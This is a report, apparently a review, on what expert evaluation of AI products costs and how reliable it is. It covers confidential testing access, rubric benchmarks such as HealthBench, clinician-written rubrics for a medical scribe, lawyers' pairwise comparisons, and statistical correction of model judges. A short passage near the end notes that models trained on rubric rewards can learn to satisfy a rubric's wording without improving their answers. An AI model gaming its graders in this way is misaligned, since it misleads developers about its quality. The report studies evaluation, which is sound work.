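Some developers have begun to allow much longer access. In September, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give outside groups access to earlier stages of development but had not yet named a partner or set terms. Two months later, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. That is long enough for careful expert work, although these evaluators specialise in AI safety rather than medicine or law.

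### Confidentiality limits who can look

The best material for testing a professional tool is often confidential. To use real patients' notes, Kothari and colleagues needed ethics approval and a version of GPT-4o that met health privacy rules. A developer without a hospital partner would find this much harder, however much it could pay. For similar reasons, the teaching chatbot team had to give up recording real consultations.

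Experts can avoid the problem by working from memory. In *Menstrual Health Education Using a Specialized Large Language Model in India* (Adhikary, Motiyani and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals wrote 200 questions they often heard from patients and answered them without looking anything up. The researchers considered new ethics approval unnecessary because the study involved no clinical interventions and people took part voluntarily and anonymously. But questions written from memory will tend to be tidy and about common conditions. A real patient's message may be longer, leave out something important or describe a condition the doctor rarely sees.

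The model can be confidential too. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. A doctor who found a serious fault under such terms might be able to warn the developer but not other doctors.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving testers deep access. Charnock and colleagues point out that these testers could leak technical secrets or learn how to get around a model's safeguards. Testers who work for several companies could also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Temporary accounts, access logs and secure reading rooms reduce the risk, but someone at the company has to set them up, and the people who know how may be busy.

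Even testers with unusually good access can't always show readers what they found. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know they can't fully check the conclusions.

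Secrecy can also protect the test itself. TasteVal's tasks remain unpublished so that developers can't train models on them, and the experts saw only a broad summary of their problem during their preparatory reading. But because the tasks are unpublished, other researchers can't check them for mistakes.

Security is a further barrier in some areas of biology, nuclear engineering and computer security. The people who know the most may have a legal duty not to discuss what they know, and a developer may not want to collect their knowledge in a file that someone could steal. Testers in these areas may also need a special version of the model, since the public version's safeguards can hide what the model can do, as Charnock and colleagues explain. It isn't clear how often these restrictions have stopped an evaluation.

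Offering experts more money also doesn't change their employers' rules. A hospital or law firm may forbid outside work, require permission for it, or worry that an employee will reveal something about a patient or client. Such restrictions could easily exclude experts who would otherwise agree to take part, but this is an inference from how these professions work, not a finding about AI projects.

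### Some experts are scarce, and some may refuse

In a narrow specialty, there may be too few experts to ask. Suppose a country has 60 specialists in children's kidney disease and one in ten agrees to help. That gives six, about as many as are needed to grade each answer reliably. But someone also has to write the reference answers, preferably people other than the graders. Adhikary and colleagues deliberately chose evaluators who had not worked on their test questions.

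Needing experts who speak a particular language narrows the choice further. There may be no kidney specialist who can judge advice in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, or only one, whose clinic is already full. Higher pay can persuade a specialist to spend time on evaluation, but no amount of money can get a new one trained before the next release. The number of projects that have failed for this reason is unknown.

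The evidence on whether experts want to take part is also weak. *What domain experts really want from contributing to AI systems* (Zauhy, 2025) describes a survey of more than 100 experts by Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research and AI work. Most said their reasons were professional interest and a wish to influence AI in their field. But Prolific sells access to such experts, and the article consists largely of favourable quotations, including praise for Prolific's vetting. It doesn't describe how Prolific ran the survey. If the experts were already working through the platform, the survey couldn't have reached those who had refused such work.

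Experts might well refuse if they thought they were training their replacement, as one of the teaching consultants joked. A larger fee may not help much, because a few hundred dollars wouldn't make up for the years of income they expect to lose. Others may not want to lose control of methods they spent decades developing. Both concerns are plausible, but nobody knows how common they are.

Contract work may also put experts off because it pays by the hour without guaranteeing regular hours. A lawyer with a busy practice can't easily keep an afternoon free each week for work that may not arrive, whereas a recent graduate may be glad of the work. If so, the panel will have more graduates and fewer partners than the developer wanted. This could explain why some of the panels described earlier were inexperienced, but small budgets could explain it equally well.

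Unpaid work is better documented. Adhikary and colleagues built MenstLLaMA, a language model that answers questions about menstrual health for people in India. They asked six unpaid clinical evaluators to read five answers to each of 200 questions and choose the best. That is 1,000 answers per person, or nearly 17 hours of work at one minute per answer.

Few senior clinicians could do that, and none of the six panel members was a qualified doctor. Three were final-year medical students, two were physician assistants and one was a sexual health therapist. The paper's abstract mentions 18 clinical experts who rated the 200 questions, but that figure seems to include 12 other volunteers who only tried the chatbot and scored it.

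Those 12 were five experienced doctors and seven postgraduate trainees, whom the researchers found by word of mouth. They gave the model an average of 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, while the first panel gave it 4.0. The two groups had different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that the doctors were stricter. The difference in tasks also meant that the most qualified reviewers never compared MenstLLaMA with its rivals.

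Money could largely remove this obstacle. The researchers used their own hardware and free credits for commercial models, and reported no extra spending on development. With even a modest budget for evaluators, they might have recruited some doctors for the first panel.

Paying evaluators can also create a conflict of interest when the money comes from the company whose model they are judging. Constantin reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture at least $1 billion over five years under a deal that includes evaluating its models. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

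### Why developers may not ask

Automatic scores are quick and easy to compare, and they can determine which models the experts see. Before the six evaluators began, Adhikary and colleagues scored ten models with programs that measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer. They kept only the best four, which excluded Gemini 1.5 Pro. This was a reasonable way to save the volunteers' time, since evaluating all ten models would have meant reading 2,200 answers each. But if a rejected model had given safer advice in words unlike the reference answer's, the evaluators would not have seen it.

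The researchers knew these scores were imperfect. They acknowledged that one of them, BLEU, which counts the words and phrases two texts share, poorly captures whether the facts agree. They included it anyway so that readers could compare their results with earlier work. A developer who replaced a familiar score with a better one, or with expert grading, would lose that comparison.

Researchers also have reason to hurry. The MenstLLaMA paper appeared in July 2025 and compared the model with GPT-4o, which was then 14 months old. Peer review may account for much of the delay, but a long round of expert grading would have added to it. Jaffe and Sherburn published results for Claude Opus 5.5 within weeks of its release, because they could compare any model with the same expert attempts. The pressure to publish probably discourages grading by hand, though none of these papers measures how much.

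The reasons are better documented for companies. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer outside evaluation takes up employees' time and can interfere with the release schedule. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh these drawbacks, since companies often invite outside testers without any legal duty to do so. That argument is weak, because a company that volunteers for a one-week evaluation may not think a four-week one is worth the trouble.

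Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late in any case, because some serious problems arise while the company is still developing the model and using it internally. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it offers the longer evaluations it recommends. But timing also affects what a developer can do about a problem. A dietitian who objects to a chatbot's advice while the team is still designing it may get the design changed, whereas a week before launch the team is more likely to add a warning.

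Developers may also miss mistakes that an expert would recognise, so a product can look better when no expert has tested it. In the hospital project, a language model used as a judge accepted 99% of what the tool extracted about patients' contacts, such as family members. When clinicians, researchers and data scientists later annotated a set of notes by hand, the tool's output matched their annotations only 72% of the time in that category. A team that had relied on the judge would have seen little reason to consult the social workers.

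Even a team that knows it needs help may not know what to ask for. The data scientists at the hospital shadowed social workers and then tried to write the model's instructions themselves, but they still didn't understand enough about the job. The old social work notes they tried to use as examples of good summaries described conversations with patients rather than what was in the records. When they asked the social workers for general requirements, the answers were too vague to turn into instructions.

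The social workers prepared for each patient by reading the records and remembering the important points, and the hospital had no template or written example of the result. Kothari and colleagues asked them for templates and examples, but the social workers didn't have enough time to produce them.

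## Can experts write their judgement down once and reuse it?

The San Francisco social workers never had time to write down what a good summary should contain. Where experts can find that time, a developer may be able to reuse what they write for every later version. The experts write a rubric for each test case, and a language model then checks each version's answers against it:

total cost = rubrics × hours per rubric × hourly rate + versions × cost of running the model

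Almost all the expense of using a rubric is in having experts write it, which the developer pays for once. Rubrics should therefore cost less than grading by hand for a product that changes often, provided that the criteria capture what the experts would have said about answers they haven't yet seen.

### How criteria become a score

HealthBench is the best-known large example. Its 262 physicians, from 60 countries, wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. An even split would give each physician about 185 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

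Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points. Suppose someone writes that their father has had chest pain for an hour, and the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them to call an ambulance | +10 | met | met | |
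| Asks about allergies and current medicines | +5 | | met | |
| Explains what to do until help arrives | +3 | | met | |
| Uses plain words | +2 | met | met | met |
| Says they could wait to see if the pain passes | −8 | | met | met |
| Total | | 12 | 12 | −6 |
| Score (total ÷ 20) | | 60% | 60% | −30% |

Answers A and B get the same score because B's extra detail offsets the penalty for its dangerous advice. A doctor comparing the two would probably choose A. A heavier penalty would fix this example, but whoever chooses the weights has to foresee the problem.

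Answer C's negative score causes a different problem, because two papers can treat it differently and report different HealthBench scores for identical answers. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it describes as the official method, which averages all the scores and then raises a negative average to zero. Under that method, A and C average 15%. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which would give 30%.

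Penalties also make rubrics hard to compare, since adding more penalties lowers the average score. *PRBench* (2025), which uses expert rubrics for law and finance, also calculates a score that accounts for the lowest possible total on each question.

### A test of 1,646 rubrics for clinical notes

The most detailed account of what reusable criteria cost comes from Canvas Medical, which makes an AI scribe called Hyperscribe. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe on 823 cases, 736 from real appointments and 87 synthetic.

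Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics, with two working separately on each case. Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the scribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, typically about five.

The researchers used a rubric only if it passed a test. A model scored the clinician's best and worst notes three times each, and every score for the best note had to be higher than every score for the worst. For example, if the best note scored 80, 82 and 85, a single score of 81 for the worst note would rule out the rubric.

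This test is sensible because it catches both criteria that express the clinician's view badly and criteria that the model can't apply consistently. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and only 3,060 passed, although some of the rest may have been early drafts. One reviewer described the difficulty of telling the best notes from the worst as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

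With the accepted rubrics, the best note scored a median of 83 percentage points higher than the worst. The researchers measured this on the same notes that each rubric had to separate to be accepted, so some gap was guaranteed. They don't report whether clinicians would have agreed with the scores the rubrics gave to other notes.

The rubrics let the company compare seven versions of its scribe without calling the clinicians back. The median score stayed at about 84% for the first four versions, despite changes to the instructions and the format. It rose to about 95% in the fifth, when the company switched to newer underlying models, and stayed there.

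### What the rubrics cost

The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months. Shah and colleagues value their time at $100 an hour and divide the total by 3,108 accepted rubrics (their table lists 3,060), which gives about $29.50 per rubric. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a rubric for each of the 823 cases for about $14 in total, or $0.02 each.

But the study used only 1,646 of the clinicians' rubrics. Spread over those, the same $91,900 comes to about $56 per rubric, or $112 per case. The unused rubrics may still be useful, but a developer who wants two tested rubrics per case should budget about $112 for each case. The price of the model's rubrics is also too low for a fair comparison, because they didn't have to pass the test.

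Whether the clinicians' rubrics saved money depends on how the company would have graded the notes without them. The company generated ten notes per case, or 8,230 notes for each version. If two clinicians had read them all at two minutes a note, they would have needed about 550 hours per version, and the rubrics would have saved time by the second version. But a developer grading by hand would probably have clinicians read far fewer notes. With one note per case, the two clinicians would need only 55 hours per version, and the rubrics would save time only from the seventeenth version.

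Longer rubrics can take far more work. Zheng and colleagues had Chinese physicians write 2,500 cases, each with a reference answer and 30 criteria. An easy case took roughly 8 hours to write and a hard one 16, and another physician spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing each case. The total is 34,600 to 39,600 hours, which would cost $3.5 million to $4 million at $100 an hour. The reported cost was about 1.6 million yuan, or roughly $6 an hour, so either the physicians earned very little or the estimated hours are too high.

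### Why the model's rubrics seemed to catch up

Shah and colleagues also asked whether the cheap rubrics would rank notes in the same order as the clinicians' rubrics. They ranked the ten notes for each case under each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Versions of the scribe | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and the model's |
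|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, if no notes tie. For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. A model ranked the notes using the clinicians' criteria, rather than the clinicians ranking them themselves, so the figures measure agreement between rubrics and only indirectly between people.

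The clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other partly because the notes got better, and not because anyone had changed the rubrics. When scores range from 40% to 90%, two rubrics can differ over small points and still agree on which notes are good, but when most notes score above 90%, one missing detail can move a note from first place to sixth. At least a quarter of the scores for the last three versions were 100%, so those scores could not be used to rank the notes.

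This explains why the clinicians' figure fell but not why the model's rose. Shah and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's rubrics getting better at ranking notes. But they describe only one rubric per case, all from the same model. The rubrics presumably stayed the same while the notes changed. Perhaps the remaining bad notes had faults so obvious that any rubric would catch them. The model's lead was also small, at 0.07, 0.03 and zero for the three versions, and the paper gives no margin of error.

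Canvas Medical had an interest in the result. It paid the clinicians and employed four of the paper's nine authors. The other five had helped evaluate the rubrics. The company is releasing the cases and rubrics, so other researchers can check the rankings. The most useful check would be for an independent group to ask new clinicians to rank some of the later notes directly.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

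The criteria in the Hyperscribe study only award points. If the scribe invents a finding such as "no masses found", this lowers the note's score only if a criterion happens to cover it.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often grading with medical rubrics misses errors. They took answers by o3 and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. They then scored both versions using the benchmark's rubric.

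The most common result was a tie. On a sample of HealthBench questions, the rubric favoured the original answer only 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean that the rubric didn't distinguish between the two answers. The rubrics in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark that averages about two criteria per question, did barely better than chance.

Most of the errors were serious. Two reviewers from a panel of doctors, medical students and other health professionals reviewed each of 117 altered answers, and in 80% of these reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. A rubric's author can easily foresee that an answer might fail to recommend a hospital visit, but not that it will recommend a hundred times the right dose of a drug the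 question never mentioned.

Adding a criterion for each type of error helped, and the rubrics then caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors. But the model that applied the criteria also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Farrow and colleagues tested artificial errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than the errors models make on their own. A high score shows only that an answer contains what the rubric lists, and the answer may also contain something dangerous.

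Long rubrics can have the opposite fault of including criteria that a good answer doesn't need to meet. To set a standard for their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of 30. The 11 AI models tested met between 40% and 52%, even though the researchers had removed cases on which earlier models did well.

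The models may simply have given better answers, but a checklist also gives credit for each listed point an answer covers and often takes nothing off for length. A busy doctor doesn't usually cover 30 points in a reply, and a patient may not want to read that many. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for response length.

### Can a model write the criteria?

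At two cents each, model-written rubrics would remove most of the fixed cost. They did well on the later Hyperscribe notes, but the evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,147 pairs of answers and asked them to pick the better one. The models were about 27 percentage points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with their own. Giving the models more computing time didn't close the gap.

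The researchers had chosen hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. The tasks were also general, such as chat and coding. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of the HealthBench physicians' criteria but missed the detailed clinical points.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o chose the better answer 56% of the time without a rubric, but only 43% of the time with an unrefined rubric written by a model. Bad criteria probably distract the judging model from what matters.

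Newer methods have the model revise its first draft of a rubric. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write five rubrics for each task and score sample answers from a strong and a weak AI model. The method keeps the rubric that best separates the two models' answers, adds criteria for anything it overlooks, and removes misleading ones. On a set of tasks that included professional and clinical ones, the resulting rubrics matched expert rubrics 9% more closely than those of the best rival automatic method. That is progress, but it doesn't show that the rubrics are as good as an expert's. Tkachenko and colleagues work for Handshake AI, a company that sells data for AI development.

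The method also assumes that the stronger model gives better answers, so it removes a criterion as misleading if the weaker model meets it clearly more often. This will usually be right, but if newer models gave students the full solution while older ones stopped after a hint, the method might delete a criterion about hints that a teacher would want to keep.

### Choosing between two answers

Experts can choose the better of two answers instead of writing a rubric that lists what a good answer contains. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparative judgement against rubrics in law. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and used 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting a reply to a motion and explaining a merger agreement to a client.

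The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level using Harvey's rubric or compared the same three answers in pairs. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task.

The lawyers made 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in 242 hours. The paper values this time at $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for those recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company. Much of the work was unpaid, so this isn't what the study cost. If every hour were valued at $125, the total would be about $30,000.

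Comparisons did much better on the main measure and took less time:

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often a single judgement favoured the intended answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations overstate the difference for any one lawyer. With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Pooling also makes the comparisons much more accurate. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task, and if each is independently right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. For a developer who can afford only one lawyer, the second row is more relevant, and the gap there is 13 percentage points.

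Pooling graders' scores did little to improve the rubrics' results, because extra graders can't help if the criteria don't cover what makes one answer better than another. On a single criterion, two answers from different levels got the same points about three-quarters of the time.

### How far to trust the legal result

The experiment depends on the "excellent" answers being better. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and thought the differences were realistic. But in 99.3% of the pairs, the answer meant to be better was also longer, so the lawyers may have been choosing partly by length.

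Yang and colleagues checked this by having Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, then by these figures the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57% of the time when both were the same length. Length would then be associated with about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. This may reflect quality rather than bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they grew. The researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the methods would remain.

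Recovering the intended order also may not be a good test of either method if senior lawyers don't share that order. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended answer in 56% of comparisons, compared with 75% for those with three years or less. The first group had only seven members and the second had three, so the difference could be chance.

The rubrics may also have been at a disadvantage. Harvey assembled its benchmark in 2024, before the model that wrote these answers existed. One of the rubrics had only two criteria, which is too few to separate three levels reliably. Nobody had tested whether the rubrics reproduced a lawyer's own choice between two answers, as Shah and colleagues did with their clinicians' rubrics before accepting them. Only about half of the clinicians' rubrics passed, so many of Harvey's might well have failed.

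The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Written criteria can reproduce an expert's preferences if the developer uses comparisons to find and remove the criteria that don't. Criteria used without this check are much less reliable.

### When to use each

Criteria work well for requirements that experts can state in advance, such as giving the right filing deadline or sending a patient to hospital. They also show the developer what went wrong. Tutors have long used criteria to mark essays, and *iRULER* (2026) found that a model's essay scores matched those of two writing tutors more closely with a rubric than without one (0.88 against 0.76 on weighted kappa, a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement).

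Comparisons are better when quality depends on the whole answer, as in a persuasive brief or a tactful letter. The clinicians in the Hyperscribe study found a patient's emotions among the hardest things to turn into criteria. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) describes a similar problem with a 16-criterion rubric for Korean essays. AI-written essays beat students' essays by an average of 18 points out of 100 and got full marks for spelling every time. The students did at least as well on creativity and natural phrasing, but the three readers agreed only weakly about those qualities.

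Comparing two answers can't show whether either is good enough. If two chatbots both recommend a dangerous dose, the better-written answer still wins. So before a release, a developer needs at least a short list of things every answer must do or avoid, however they choose between versions.

Comparisons also lose their speed advantage as the number of versions grows, since three versions make three pairs and ten make 45. At the speeds in *JudgmentBench*, comparing every pair is faster than scoring each answer for up to five versions and slower from six onwards. A developer can avoid this by comparing each new version only with the current one, though this makes the overall ranking less precise. Model judges can also make comparisons. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested followed the intended order better when comparing answers than when using rubrics, although a model may also favour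 longer answers.

A developer with a limited budget could combine comparisons with written criteria. Experts would first choose between pairs of answers of similar length and explain their choices. They would then turn the explanations into criteria and test the criteria on other pairs they had already judged. The developer could use the criteria that passed for routine checks, and the experts would go back to comparing answers for qualities the criteria did not cover.

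### How a rubric goes out of date

The cost of a rubric stays fixed only while the rubric works. One sign that a rubric is becoming less useful is that almost every answer gets nearly full marks, as happened after four versions of Hyperscribe. The rubric can still show whether a new version is much worse, but not which of two good versions is better. Developers can delay this by choosing harder cases, as OpenAI did with a subset of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations.

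A rubric can become less useful sooner if models are trained on it. Developers increasingly use rubric scores as rewards, which teaches a model to produce whatever earns points. Chen and colleagues describe how fixed criteria then stop separating good answers from bad ones, and models can learn to satisfy the wording without improving the answer. Developers should therefore reserve some rubrics for testing only.

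Professional standards also change. When a guideline lowers the recommended dose of a drug, a criterion based on the old dose will penalise correct answers. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating rubrics from guidelines, criticises HealthBench for not linking its criteria to medical evidence. Without such links, someone may have to reread all 48,562 HealthBench criteria to find the ones a new guideline affects. Recording a source and date beside each criterion would take its author about a minute and make that search much easier.

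New versions of a model can also make mistakes that the experts had no reason to expect when they wrote the criteria, so someone with the right training has to keep reading a few answers from each version. When the criteria change, old scores can't be compared with new ones, but a developer who has kept the earlier versions' answers can have the grading model rescore them for very little money.

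## Can a model do most of the judging while experts check a sample?

When developers have experts grade a few of each version's answers, they usually do it only to decide whether to trust the model judge. If the judge's grades match the expert's often enough, they report the judge's score for everything. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the experts' grades, which could have been used to correct the judge's score.

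The correction takes four steps:

1. The judge grades every output as a pass or a fail.
2. The developer draws a random calibration sample, and experts grade it without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The developer calculates the average difference between the experts' grades and the judge's on that sample.
4. The developer adds this difference to the judge's average for all the outputs.

Suppose a model judge passes 78% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. Experts grade 500 of those answers and pass 350 (70%), while the judge passes 385 of the same 500 (77%). The judge's pass rate on the sample is 7 percentage points too high, so subtracting 7 points from 78% gives a corrected pass rate of 71%.

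### The formula

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the statistics of this correction for machine predictions of any kind. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the estimate is:

pass rate = mean of the judge's grades on N outputs + mean of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on n sampled outputs

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second term picks up any tendency to be harsh or lenient. Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one random sample to another, is:

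variance = Var(judge's grade) / N + Var(expert's grade − judge's grade) / n

This formula treats the N outputs as separate from the n that experts grade, which makes little difference when N is much larger than n. Running a judge is cheap, so N can be large enough that the first term is close to zero. The precision then depends on how many outputs the experts grade and how much the difference between their grades and the judge's varies across outputs. Without a judge, the variance would be Var(expert's grade) / n, so the judge saves expert time only if that difference varies less than the experts' grades do.

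### Why 85% agreement saves less than a third

Suppose the true pass rate is 70% and the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. Its raw score would also be 70%, but the developer couldn't know that this was correct without the experts.

The variance of the experts' grades is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the judge agrees with the experts on 85% of answers, the difference between their grades is 0 for those answers, +1 for 7.5% and −1 for the other 7.5%, which gives a variance of 0.15. The developer therefore needs 0.15 / 0.21 = 71% as many expert grades as before, or about 29% fewer. If the judge agrees 95% of the time, the developer needs about 76% fewer.

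A model judge reduces the number of expert grades needed by less than its agreement rate suggests, because each disagreement adds a lot of uncertainty. The average expert grade is 0.7, so a pass (1) is 0.3 from the average and a fail (0) is 0.7 from it, but the judge's and expert's grades differ by 1 whenever they disagree. At 79% agreement, these differences vary as much as the experts' grades, so the developer needs just as many expert grades with the judge as without it. Below 79%, the developer needs more.

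Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

pass rate = experts' mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The developer estimates the best value from the sample. In this example, the best λ equals the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts', and the saving is the square of that correlation. Because the errors balance, the correlation equals Cohen's kappa. At 85% agreement, kappa is 0.64, so the saving is about 41%.

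| Agreement with experts | Saving, original formula | Saving, tuned formula | Expert grades needed for a margin of ±3 points, tuned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (chance) | −100% | 0% | 896 |
| 70% | −43% | 8% | 823 |
| 79% | 0% | 25% | 672 |
| 85% | 29% | 41% | 526 |
| 95% | 76% | 78% | 201 |

If each grade takes ten minutes and experts are paid $100 an hour, grading each version with experts alone would cost about $14,900. Using an 85% judge with the tuned formula would reduce that to about $8,800.

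The savings also depend on the kind of errors the judge makes. If a judge with 85% agreement errs only by being too lenient, the savings under the original formula are 39% instead of 29%, because a consistent bias is easier to correct than errors in both directions. Savings are harder to achieve when failures are rare, because a judge that approves everything can have a very high agreement rate and still save nothing.

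The sample also can't include examples that were used to adjust the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the correction is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used to correct them. A developer who has adjusted the judge's instructions to match experts' assessments more closely, as the teaching chatbot team did, needs new expert grades for the correction. The judge will probably agree with experts more closely on the examples used to adjust its instructions than on others.

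### When the judge is no better than the model

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a roughly correct score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can still score a model up to 15 points too high or too low. Because the error can differ between models, a developer who knows only the agreement rate can't be sure of ranking two models correctly unless their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

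A model judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the developer uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus ten more. Model A gives the same wrong answer as the judge on the other 15 questions, so it scores 95. Model B does so on only ten questions, so it scores 90, although it is the better model.

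A calibration sample for each model corrects the ranking but may not save much work. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this kind of correction can save at most half of the expert labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. In the example where the judge is right only 70% of the time, the saving would be about 8%.

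This is discouraging for a company testing its newest model, which may be better than any available judge. It may matter less when experts have written a rubric or reference answer for the judge. The judge then has information the model lacked, and may identify a good answer it could not have written.

### How closely current judges match experts

The most detailed medical evidence comes from ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade 11 models' answers to 250 cases, marking each criterion as met or not met, which gave 82,500 decisions per group. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met" and equals 1 when two graders always agree.

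| Graders compared | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One physician group and the other | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 and the physicians | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the physicians | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' decisions, and the physicians | 0.826 |

By this measure, the judges agreed with physicians about as well as the two groups of physicians agreed with each other. Li and colleagues report a similar result for HealthBench, where macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

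But GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups, so its raw scores were 14 to 17 points lower. The macro-F1 figure alone barely shows this difference, but a calibration sample would correct it.

The trained judge may do less well on new cases than this result suggests. Zheng and colleagues tested it on answers from models it hadn't seen in training, but it seems to have trained on other models' answers to the same 250 cases. Training it also took more than 50,000 physician decisions, far more than most developers could collect.

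Model judges do worse at predicting which of two answers people will prefer. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If each side wins half the comparisons and the judge errs equally often in each direction, the original formula would require about 27% more human judgements than using no judge, while the tuned formula would require about 13% fewer. The researchers also trained a program to predict where the judge would agree with people, so that they could use the judge's verdicts only there. The people in this study weren't necessarily experts, but OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval and the GPT-4 judge compared with dietitians in 2024 agreed with experts at similar rates.

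Agreement between models and experts can vary widely within one profession. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* tested models on five expert-labelled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, giving the models the same written guidelines as the experts. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 matched the experts on 84% to 87% of items in a dataset of contract clauses, but on only 43% to 47% in one about the parts of court decisions. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the average accuracy of all four.

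Newer models would probably score higher, so those percentages are mainly historical. But the gap between the two legal datasets is still a good reason to test a judge on the exact task it will do, rather than assume it is "good at law".

### How many outputs should experts see?

Developers can use a small pilot to plan how many outputs experts need to grade. Suppose 200 expert grades would be enough without a judge, and the pilot suggests that the judge's grades explain 70% of the variation in the experts' grades. By Kim's formula, 65 expert grades are enough if the judge grades 2,000 outputs. Having the judge grade more outputs barely helps, because the number of expert grades needed can never fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60.

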